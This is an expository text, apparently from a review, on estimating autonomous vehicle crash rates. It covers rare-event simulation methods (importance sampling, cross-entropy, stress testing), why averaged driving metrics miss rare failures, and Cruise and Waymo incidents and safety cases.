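A simulator can run thousands of drives at once without endangering anyone, so a developer could use one to collect the missing evidence on rare events before a new policy reaches the road. But serious crashes are so rare that simply running more drives is far too slow a way to estimate their rate.

### The cost of random simulation

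The simplest method, naive Monte Carlo, draws traffic situations at random, as often as they occur on the road, then runs the policy in each and counts the failures. If a run fails with probability p, then N runs produce about pN failures. As with crash counts from road driving, the standard error relative to the count is about 1/√(pN). To get it down to 10%, we need

N ≈ 1/(0.1² × p) = 100/p

which is enough runs to see about 100 failures. A failure probability of one in a million takes 100 million runs. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the example of a one-in-a-billion failure, which takes 100 billion.

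In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a computer cluster took three weeks to simulate four versions of an encounter between two cars at a junction. For the safest version, it took 707 million runs to find 1,028 failures. The simulator was very simple, and the researchers had made the car's sensors noisy enough to keep failures reasonably common.

### Importance sampling

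Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Let x stand for everything random in a run, r(x) for its probability density on the road, and q(x) for the density we choose to sample from. Then

p = ∫ 1[x fails] r(x) dx = ∫ 1[x fails] · (r(x)/q(x)) · q(x) dx

where 1[x fails] is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. So we can draw runs from q, give each failure the weight r(x)/q(x), and average over all the runs. If drivers cut in at a certain moment once in 10,000 times and the simulator makes them do it once in 10, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash.

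The average is correct for any q that can produce every possible failure, but a bad choice of q makes it very noisy. The ideal q would produce only failures, in proportion to how often they really occur. Every weight would then equal p, and a single run would give the exact answer, but we would have to know p already to build this q.

Suppose the only random thing in a run is a sideways gust of wind, X, which follows a standard normal distribution and is positive when it comes from the left. The policy leaves its lane if X is above 4.75, which has a probability of 1.02 in a million. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 100 million runs to estimate this probability.

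Instead, we draw gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4.75 with the same spread. About half the runs now fail, and each failure has the weight

w(x) = exp(−4.75x + 4.75²/2)

which is about 1/79,000 at the threshold and smaller for stronger gusts. With γ = 4.75 and Q(z) for the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z, the variance of one weighted run, relative to p², is

e^(γ²) · Q(2γ) / Q(γ)² − 1 ≈ 6.4 − 1 = 5.4

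Dividing by 0.1² gives about 540 runs.

### A small error on the wrong answer

Suppose the policy also fails in gusts from the right, when X is below −4.9. The true failure probability rises to 1.50 in a million. But a run drawn from around 4.75 has a chance of only about 2.5 × 10⁻²² of landing below −4.9, so we will never see one. Our 540 runs still give about 1.02 in a million, which is a third too low, with a standard error of 10%. More runs would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

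The method is still unbiased, because a run that did land below −4.9 would have a weight of about 10¹⁵, which would make up for all the tests that missed it. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that this is a general danger. When the sampling covers only one of two such regions, the estimate settles on that region's share while the reported error stays small.

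If we know about both regions, we can centre half the runs on 4.75 and half on −4.9, which gives a 10% error with about 620 runs. If we don't, we can use a safeguard that Corso and colleagues describe, called defensive importance sampling, which mixes in some runs from the ordinary distribution. If these make up a tenth of the total, no weight can exceed 10, which limits how noisy the estimate can be. But in our example that means only about 54 ordinary runs, each with a one-in-two-million chance of revealing the gusts from the right.

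### The cross-entropy method

Real traffic has hundreds of random quantities, and nobody knows in advance which combinations are dangerous. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, let an algorithm search for them:

1. They trained several neural networks to imitate drivers recorded on a Californian highway. The differences between the networks give a probability distribution over human-like driving styles.
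2. Each simulated run draws a driving style for the five other cars from this distribution, along with starting positions, headings and speeds. The cars then drive about 2 km.
3. The danger of a run is its lowest time to collision (TTC).
4. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of runs, keeps roughly the most dangerous 1%, and shifts the sampling distribution towards them. It repeats this with the new distribution until the runs are as dangerous as the event of interest.
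5. A final batch from the resulting distribution gives the weighted estimate.

In the fourth step, the algorithm chooses the parameters θ of the sampling density q_θ that maximise

Σᵢ 1[xᵢ is in the dangerous share] · w(xᵢ) · log q_θ(xᵢ)

The weight w makes dangerous runs count more when they are likely on real roads. In the experiments, the search learned to box in the tested car and to speed up the cars behind it by 20%.

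One tested policy was an end-to-end network that drove from camera images and lidar, a laser sensor. The figures below are the estimated chances, per 100,000 runs, that its TTC falls below four thresholds, with standard errors. Each estimate used 50,000 runs.

| TTC below | Cross-entropy method | Naive Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |
| 0.23 s | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 |
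| 0.24 s | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 |
| 0.25 s | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

O'Kelly and colleagues report that their method produces 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random simulation. Precision improves less, with the standard error at 0.22 s falling from 41% of the estimate to 31%. The search also needed 20,000 runs of its own.

All four cross-entropy estimates are also lower than the naive ones, and at 0.24 s the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. This could be chance, especially as the rows share the same runs, but we would also expect it if the search had missed some dangerous situations. The sampling distributions in this study have a single peak, so they can't concentrate on two separate kinds of danger at once.

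For a simpler policy without a camera, the search probably wasn't worth it. It took 500,000 runs, and another 100,000 gave an estimated rate of about 2 in 100,000, with a relative standard error of 45%. Judging by the researchers' longer test without the search, 600,000 ordinary runs would have given an error of about 37%. Methods like this are worthwhile when events are much rarer, or when many tests can share one search.

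### Neural bridge sampling

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes another approach, subset simulation, which estimates a small probability in stages as a product of larger ones. For example, one in a million is the product of six probabilities of 0.1. The first stage estimates how often the TTC falls below a mild limit, the second estimates how often it also falls below a stricter limit among those runs, and so on. If we could draw independent runs at every stage, 5,400 runs per stage (32,400 in all) would give a total error of 10%.

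The hard part is drawing runs at the later stages. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the strict limits with gradual ones. At stage k, the sampling density is proportional to

r(x) · exp(−βₖ · max(0, f(x) − γ))

where f(x) is a safety score, γ is the failure threshold and βₖ starts at zero and rises with each stage. Runs that are far from failing become steadily less likely. The algorithm moves existing runs towards danger by following the slope of f, while r(x) keeps them plausible. A neural network also transforms the runs of each stage so that successive stages overlap more, which makes the ratio between them easier to estimate. The product of these ratios, with a correction at the last stage, gives p.

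One test of this method used two learned policies that play a simple racing game from its images. Their average scores were almost identical, at 903 and 899, but the chance of a disastrous score, 150 or less, was about 25 in a million for one and 9.5 in a million for the other. A developer comparing only the averages would have missed that one policy failed about 2.6 times as often as the other.

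With the same number of simulations, neural bridge sampling reduced the variance of these estimates about five- and eightfold compared with naive Monte Carlo. The random errors were still 48% and 35%, so a single comparison at this threshold could rank the policies wrongly. The game also has no traffic, and only the shape of the track varies.

### Adaptive stress testing

If the aim is to fix a policy, finding its crashes may be enough. Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent by reinforcement learning to make the tested vehicle crash in the most likely way. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in front.

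At each step, the agent adds an error to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position and loses more points for less likely errors. If the run ends without a collision, the agent also gets a penalty that grows with the closest distance between the vehicles. The agent therefore looks for plausible sensor errors that cause a crash.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% |
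| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

The third method repeatedly keeps the 30% of runs that came closest to a collision and trains a diffusion model to produce more like them. It found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and needed much less extreme sensor errors, whereas stress testing tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. The commercial planner was also harder to make crash than the planners in most research. It had no collisions in ordinary runs, while the Intelligent Driver Model collided in 40.1% of them.

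None of these percentages is a crash rate in traffic. The 94.6% measures how good the agent is at causing crashes, so it could be high even for a very safe truck. By the rule of three, the 2,000 runs without a collision only rule out a collision rate above 0.15% for this cut-in with this noise model. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate problems.

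Reinforcement learning can also estimate a failure rate if it tracks the importance weights. Corso and colleagues trained several agents to approximate the whole distribution of failures, then combined their runs by importance sampling. They demonstrated the method on a simulated pendulum, where ordinary stress testing had converged on a single type of failure.

### Training the traffic to cause crashes

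The largest reported gains come from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). In its simulations, the surrounding cars behave like ordinary traffic nearly all the time, but at selected moments one of them makes a hostile move, such as a sudden cut-in, with a probability that a neural network has learned.

Keeping such moves rare is essential. A run's weight is a product with one factor for every decision by another car:

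w = Πₖ r(uₖ | sₖ) / q(uₖ | sₖ)

Here sₖ is the traffic situation at step k and uₖ is what the other cars do in it. If the simulator changed their behaviour at every step, each weight would be a product of hundreds of factors, and the weights would vary enormously. But if it changes their behaviour at only a few steps, the factors for all the other steps are exactly 1.

Training the network is difficult because almost nothing in ordinary driving affects whether a crash happens. The method therefore discards the uninformative moments, which is why it is called "dense". In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of all time steps. A network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

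The following table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
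| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two-lane highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic as in ordinary traffic. The number of tests needed fell by a smaller factor because the crashes had unequal weights. These counts exclude the simulations used to train the traffic, but the same traffic also worked for a second driving model without retraining.

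In the track tests, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware drove on empty tracks while a computer added virtual cars around it. The car's steering, brakes and computing delays therefore affected the results. But its sensors had no real cars to detect, so the tests are weak evidence about perception.

The simulated results are more convincing than the track results because they were checked against ordinary tests. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million such tests on the two-lane highway, and the crash rate and types of crash agreed with the weighted estimates, though the ordinary tests produced only about 37 crashes. No comparable check was possible on the tracks, where the reported precision was calculated from the same 156 or 117 tests as the estimate. If the trained traffic rarely produced some kind of crash, those tests could miss it with no sign that anything was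 missing, as in the example with gusts from the right.

### Bounding the failure region

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, try to prevent this kind of underestimate by calculating an upper bound on the failure rate instead of a best guess. They assume that if a situation causes a failure, so does any situation that is more extreme in every respect, so any situation that is milder in every respect than a safe one is also safe.

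Suppose a policy copes when the car ahead brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m away. Under this assumption, it must also cope with 3 m/s² from 25 m, but we don't yet know about 5 m/s² from 25 m. The method works like this:

1. Run a first batch of simulations and label each one safe or failed.
2. Mark every situation that is milder than some safe run as safe, and treat all others as possible failures. This enlarged region must contain every real failure.
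3. Train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary, and adjust it until everything it calls safe is in the area already marked safe.
4. Find the most likely point in each part of the enlarged region and sample around all of these points.

The final step estimates the probability of the enlarged region, which is at least as high as the true failure probability. A poor first batch makes this upper bound too pessimistic but still valid.

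On a test problem with two failure regions, a basic cross-entropy search found only one. Its estimate was about 50% too low, although its reported error was below 5% in most cases. The new method's upper and lower bounds always contained the true value. In a car-following test, the researchers needed about 1,000 runs, or 400 seconds, to check whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million, while naive Monte Carlo would have taken 3.7 months.

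The car in that test followed the Intelligent Driver Model, for which harder braking ahead is nearly always more dangerous. A learned policy might instead stop for a lorry that brakes hard but fail to detect one that slows gently. In the junction tests described earlier, one policy both passed and failed the same turn after almost identical approaches. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply when the assumption fails, so for end-to-end policies the method is mainly a more careful way to search for failures.

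### Recent tests of end-to-end policies

Several 2026 studies look for failures of end-to-end policies in dangerous situations but don't estimate how often those situations occur. In the parked-car test described earlier, Bulat and colleagues also estimate how likely a planner is to try to pass at each gap width, and how likely it is to get through without contact. They do the same for the time between oncoming cars at a left turn. These estimates show where a planner starts attempting maneuvers it can't complete safely.

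*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tests driving models that reason in words before they act. It adds a stationary vehicle to 24 reconstructed street scenes in the AlpaSim simulator. Front collisions rose from about one in four runs to about four in five.

To turn such results into a crash rate, we would need to add up, over all hazards,

(how often the hazard occurs per mile) × (chance of a crash when it does)

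These studies estimate only the second factor, the chance of a crash once the hazard appears. If that chance is 80%, a hazard that appears once every 10,000 miles causes a crash every 12,500 miles on average, and one that appears once every 10 million miles causes a crash every 12.5 million. The 80% figure is alarming in either case, but we can't calculate the crash rate per mile from it alone.

*SPHINX* (2026) argues for generating test scenarios from evidence about how a particular policy fails, partly so that developers can retrain the policy on them. This should find more faults than random variation does, but a count of generated failures isn't a rate either. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises studies that report failure rates without showing that they reflect real-world outcomes. In one of its examples, only 4 of 52 scenarios were really different, because the others varied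 only in objects that didn't affect the tested car.

### Errors in the traffic model

Every method here that produces a rate also needs the density r(x), which describes how often each situation occurs. Sinha and colleagues assume it is known, as do Scher and colleagues. O'Kelly and colleagues fit it to recorded traffic, as do Feng and colleagues. Recordings capture ordinary driving well but contain few of the extreme events that cause crashes.

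In the wind example, we assumed that gusts follow a standard normal distribution. Here is what happens if that is slightly wrong, counting only gusts from the left:

| True distribution of gusts | Share above 2 | Share above 4.75 (failure) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal, as assumed | 2.3% | 1.0 per million |
| Normal, with a 10% larger standard deviation | 3.5% | 7.9 per million |
| Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation | 2.5% | 840 per million |

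A 10% error in the standard deviation, which is typical with 50 measurements, makes the estimate nearly eight times too low. The error is larger in the last row, where the true distribution is Student's t, a bell curve with heavier tails, so extreme values are more common. Up to two standard deviations it is hard to tell from the normal curve, but the true failure rate is about 800 times the estimate. The standard error calculated from the 540 runs would still be 10%, because it covers only the randomness of the simulation.

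Using the recorded data without fitting a curve doesn't solve this. If we had 10,000 recorded gusts from the assumed normal distribution, there would be a 99% chance that none exceeded 4.75. A simulator that only replayed them would then give a failure rate of zero.

*Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) examines when missing extreme values matter most for estimating the chance that a sum of many random quantities exceeds a high limit. If the quantities have light tails, the sum usually exceeds the limit because many of them are somewhat large, so missing the extremes has little effect on the estimate. When the tails are heavy, one enormous value is usually responsible, and an estimate from data without such values leaves out nearly all of the risk.

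By analogy, we could probably use ordinary traffic data to estimate the rate of crashes caused by several slightly late reactions. It is much harder to estimate the rate of crashes caused by one driver's extraordinary action, such as driving the wrong way down a motorway. Huang and colleagues also found that, for heavy tails, resampling the data, a standard way of measuring uncertainty, greatly understates that uncertainty, even when the number of data points is close to 1/p.

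O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their search can still find dangerous situations when the traffic model is wrong. That seems right, but it only supports using the method to find faults, not trusting the rate it estimates.

Importance sampling does let us check how the estimate changes with the traffic model, because r(x) appears only in the weights and we can replace it and recalculate from the same runs. In the wind example, the original 540 runs would give the rate for the 10% larger standard deviation with an error of about 9%. A developer could therefore report a range of crash rates for a range of plausible traffic models. The check doesn't work for Student's t, because the weights then grow without limit as the gusts get stronger, and 540 runs contain hardly any of the strongest gusts.

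## Which dangerous events do all these metrics miss?

Suppose evaluators score a policy on 100 hours of recorded driving at ten frames a second, or 3.6 million frames. The policy fails to detect a cyclist for two seconds, and its planned path is 5 m off during that time. Those 20 frames add only 20 × 5 m / 3,600,000 ≈ 0.03 mm to the average displacement error. The policy would have to make 360 such mistakes, or about one every 17 minutes, to raise the average by 1 cm.

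Squaring the errors barely helps. If the policy is 0.5 m off everywhere else, the lapse raises its root-mean-square error from 0.5 m to 0.50014 m. Closed-loop averages have the same weakness. A policy that completes all 220 Bench2Drive routes and hits one pedestrian but makes no other mistake gets a Driving Score of 99.8.

An evaluator who looked at the largest errors instead of the average would find the cyclist, along with many harmless cases in which the policy chose a different lane from the human. But this works only if the recordings contain the dangerous moment.

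### The curse of rarity

*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) argues that rare events are a problem for training as well as testing. A network learns by estimating a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its parameters, from a sample of driving moments. Most moments contain almost no information about avoiding crashes, but they still add noise to the estimate.

Let ρ be the share of moments that are critical for safety. Liu and Feng compare the usual gradient estimate with one that sets the contribution of every ordinary moment to zero. Both are right on average, but their variances differ:

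variance using all moments ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using critical moments only

If one moment in a million is critical, the usual estimate has at least a million times the variance, so it needs at least a million times as many samples to be equally precise.

This result assumes that gradients are about as large in ordinary moments as in critical ones. Liu and Feng consider this assumption realistic early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. Once a network handles ordinary driving well, its gradients there are probably smaller, so the penalty may be much less than a millionfold.

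One remedy is to train only on critical moments, as the dense reinforcement learning described earlier does, but someone has to identify those moments. Liu and Feng point out that they must include both crashes and near misses that the car handled well, because the network can't learn from crashes alone what it should have done instead.

Dangerous moments are also hard to detect while driving because they are so rare. Suppose a detector recognises 99% of dangerous moments and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of ordinary ones. If one moment in a million is dangerous, only about one alarm in 1,000 is genuine. The car would be unusable if it braked at every alarm, but it couldn't ignore them without missing the real danger.

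### The heavy tail

So far we have assumed that developers know which rare events to look for. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) imagines two worlds where they don't, and where a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In each world, a developer tests for a billion miles and fixes everything that goes wrong.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
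| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen during the test | practically all | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | very many | 1.01 million |

In the second world, a thousand successful fixes make the car only 1% better. The heavy-tail argument is that each remaining event is very unlikely, but there are so many of them that together they account for most of the risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that fixing failures as they occur in driving might never make a car safe enough, and that cars need a way to detect unfamiliar situations.

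Koopman's numbers are an illustration, and his slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". A developer could test the idea by counting repeats. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, says that

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (all surprises seen)

This is close to zero in the first world and about 99% in the second. But it is hard to decide what counts as a kind. If a car drives past a sign for a closed slip road one month and between traffic cones the next, we could call that one fault seen twice or two new faults. The narrower a developer's categories are, the heavier the tail they will find.

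Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data. He says this makes every mistake a car makes without an equipment defect an edge case. The argument is then harder to test, because no such mistake could count against it. His more useful point is that a dangerous situation may consist entirely of familiar things. A pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks similar to a construction worker holding a portable one, but the car should drive on after stopping at the fixed sign and wait at the portable one.

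### How much does a scenario catalogue cover?

A list of test scenarios covers little because of combinations like these. Bench2Drive has 44 traffic situations, 23 weather conditions and 12 towns, which makes 12,144 combinations. Its 220 routes cover at most 1.8% of them. Many combinations may be impossible or unimportant, but the total also leaves out everything the designers didn't list.

Coverage measured in miles can be just as misleading. If a catalogue represents 99.99% of all miles driven but crashes are 10,000 times as frequent per mile in the rest, about half of all crashes happen outside the catalogue.

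Rare-event simulation can search a catalogue more thoroughly, but it can't find a situation that its traffic model never produces. Human graders, as in Waymo's Rater Feedback Score, can judge strange scenes only after someone has found them. Kodiak, a self-driving truck company, counts missing evidence against its own system, which pushes its engineers towards scenarios they have explored too little. This rule seems sensible for known gaps, but it can't reveal how many gaps nobody has noticed.

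Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, similarly criticize industry safety standards for concentrating on hazards that someone has already identified. The incidents below show several ways this approach can fail.

### An untested scenario

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

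The woman walked across the Cruise car's lane. A learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived, so the car sped up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane. She then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The predicted paths for her and the other car in that lane were consistent with a collision, but Cruise's software didn't account for one.

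The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her at 18.6 mph. Braking as she entered would have avoided contact, but the car didn't issue a braking command for another half second.

Time to collision would have given little warning here, because it measures the danger between the tested car and another road user, and this danger began between two other road users. The situation would have been easy to test in a simulator if anyone had thought of it. Cruise employees later used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked her.

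### Conduct after a crash

The car stopped with the woman underneath it. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and a twentieth of a second later the car began to pull over, a routine meant to reduce risk. It dragged her about 20 feet before the software detected that a wheel was slipping. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving.

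Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that the engineering consultancy Exponent found. The system failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's position wrong. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have stayed put and investigated.

The scores described earlier measure almost nothing about this second half of the crash. HUGSIM ends a run at the first collision, and CARLA's Driving Score can reward the wrong response. A car that hits a pedestrian halfway along a route scores 50 × 0.50 = 25 if it stays where it is, but 100 × 0.50 = 50 if it drives on and finishes without another infraction.

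### Harm that a score doesn't count

Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo explains one cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. A software release from August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its stop arm was still out, because the system inferred that they were in the bus's way.

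The filing doesn't specify whether the prediction method was learned. It lists 12 police citations and no collisions, so a crash count would miss the fault. NAVSIM's extended score has a check for traffic lights but none for school buses. The fault would increase displacement error if the recordings included stopped buses, but it would affect too few frames to change the average much.

Twelve passes without a collision are only mildly reassuring, because the chance of a collision could still be as high as about 22% per pass (the 95% upper confidence bound).

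Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. A year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the fix was installed. The fix may still have helped, because it had been in place for nearly a year and the faulty release for only a few months. But the later incidents cast doubt on the assumption in Koopman's example that every fault found in testing goes away. He now suspects that end-to-end learning makes some bad behaviors hard to train out.

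### Caution before a danger appears

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA began investigating whether the car had been cautious enough for the time and place, and how it behaved after the impact. Its summary doesn't mention any learned component.

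An injury count includes this crash, but near-miss measures can't assess the caution that might have prevented it. Until the child was visible, there was no time to collision to calculate. Suppose a child appears 8 m ahead of a car that responds in 0.3 s and brakes at 8 m/s². From 5 m/s, the car stops with nearly 5 m to spare. From 10 m/s, it hits the child at about 4.5 m/s. (These are not the speeds in Santa Monica.)

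The important decision is how fast to drive past the parked cars before any sign of a child. When nobody runs out, a score that includes progress is higher for the faster policy. Imitation error is lower for whichever policy is closer to the recorded driver, even if that driver was going too fast.

### Faults shared by a fleet

Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas a human driver who misreads a road sign usually affects only one car. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is that the software failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

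Waymo updated its cars in June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo took its cars off all freeways. Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles and issued a second recall because cars failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

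Shared faults also undermine the statistics. The usual error for a count assumes independent events, so the 13 events in April and May would have a relative error of 1/√13, or 28%. If the events on each day had a single cause, the calculation should use the three clusters of one, five and seven events:

√(1² + 5² + 7²) / 13 ≈ 67%

A failure rate per car can hide whether cars fail independently or all at once. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, quotes Koopman on what happens if all the traffic lights in a city fail and 98% of a fleet's 1,000 cars cope. If the failures are independent, about 20 cars get stuck in each power cut, and rarely more than 30. A shared fault that appears in one power cut out of 50 would give the same 2% average failure rate, but all 1,000 cars would get stuck in that power cut and none in the other 49.

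All the cars would then need help at once. If ten remote assistants each take two minutes per car, they can clear 20 cars in four minutes but need more than three hours for 1,000. This is plausible, since eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* mentions that Waymo had to pull its cars during a blackout in San Francisco. Bench2Drive and NAVSIM test one car at a time, so they can't measure this risk.

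### What would have registered each incident

| What happened | Was a learned component implicated? | What would have registered it |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car speeds up near a pedestrian, then hits her | Yes, the model that predicted her movements | A simulator's collision check, if someone had built the scenario; injury counts |
| Cruise car drags her while pulling over | Unclear | Injury severity, but not a simple collision count |
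| Waymo cars pass stopped school buses | Possibly, since the fault followed a change in prediction | A specific rule check, or police citations |
| Waymo car hits a child in Santa Monica | Not stated | Injury counts; near-miss measures only once the child was visible |
| Waymo cars enter closed freeway lanes | Not stated | A road-boundary check, if the map included the temporary closure |

For most of these incidents, a suitable metric is easy to design once we know what happened. To catch the dragging, for example, a simulator could keep running after a collision and check that the car doesn't move until someone has found the pedestrian. Knowing in advance which checks to include is much harder.

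### Can a fleet with these incidents still be safe?

Defenders of robotaxis can reasonably reply that human drivers also pass stopped school buses and hit pedestrians, and that a fleet with some alarming failures may still injure fewer people. Waymo's injury record, which already includes crashes like the one in Santa Monica, is far better than its human benchmark. A recall doesn't show that a fleet is more dangerous than human drivers, and a company that monitors its cars closely may report faults that nobody would notice in people.

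The injury record is therefore strong evidence about average harm on the streets where the cars have driven. But crash statistics leave out problems such as passing school buses and blocking emergency vehicles, as Tsipursky (2026) points out in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*. To judge those, we would need to know how often human drivers do the same things. Waymo reviewed such figures for school buses before it decided on the recall. Its published comparison excludes freeways, so it does not cover the freeway incidents.

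Hundreds of millions of miles of driving can contain very little evidence about events that affect a whole city, such as power cuts and earthquakes, because the relevant sample size is the number of events rather than miles. If a fleet gets through one major blackout without trouble, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its chance of failure in such an event is at most 95%. After ten blackouts without trouble, that upper limit is still about 26%.

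A company also can't use a good average to decide what to do about a fault it has just discovered. Cruise's chief executive called the dragging in San Francisco an "extremely rare event" and cited the fleet's overall safety record as a reason to keep the cars running. But even an excellent record was no reason to expect the same software to behave differently the next time a pedestrian was trapped under a car.

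## What evidence do developers and regulators require before deployment?

No metric described so far can justify putting a car on the road without a driver on its own, so developers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. The safety case must also include an argument that connects the evidence to a claim about safety, and each step of that argument needs evidence too.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

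Suppose a developer claims that its car will hit at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians who step out from between parked cars, and supports the claim with 3,000 different simulations of this situation, none of which ended in a collision. By the rule of three, the collision rate in the simulator is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

But the claim is about real pedestrians, so it also depends on the simulator reproducing the collisions that would happen on a street. To check this, the developer repeats 60 of the runs on a test track with a mannequin, and the car stops in time in all of them. By the same rule, the simulator could still be missing a collision in up to 5% of cases. The limit for real pedestrians is roughly the sum of the two, 5.1%, which is 51 times the 0.1% originally claimed. The 60 track runs alone would have given a limit of 5%, so the 3,000 simulated runs did not lower it.

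Comparing distances works better than counting collisions. Suppose the car never stops more than 0.3 m further forward on the track than in the simulator, and in all 3,000 simulated runs it stops at least 1.5 m short of the pedestrian. A real collision would then require a simulator error at least five times as large as any measured on the track. The 3,000 runs are therefore some evidence of safety, but not proof, because the simulator might be much less accurate at dusk or in rain.

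Regulators have started to ask about this link. An amendment to the UN's draft rules, proposed in June 2026, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

### Waymo's release criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that Waymo uses to judge a new release before deploying it.

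| Criterion | What Waymo looks at |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed and reduced known hazards, including foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible and how harmful an attack would be |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to other people's surprising actions, compared with a model of an attentive driver |
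| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | How often the car breaks traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
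| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with reported bugs, judged by the worst plausible harm |
| Risk management | Whether engineers have resolved the remaining known risks on time |
| Field safety | How well the company monitors cars in service and responds to problems |

None of the twelve measures imitation error. Two compare the car directly with human drivers, but on collisions and injuries rather than paths, so a car does not score worse on either for braking earlier than a person would.

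At Waymo, someone responsible for each method writes a report on the release. A committee of senior leaders then makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can also limit the risk by capping the fleet's mileage, choosing the cities or introducing the release gradually. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation but uses no formula to combine the results. Favarò and colleagues think it is currently impossible to add up all the risks in a single number.

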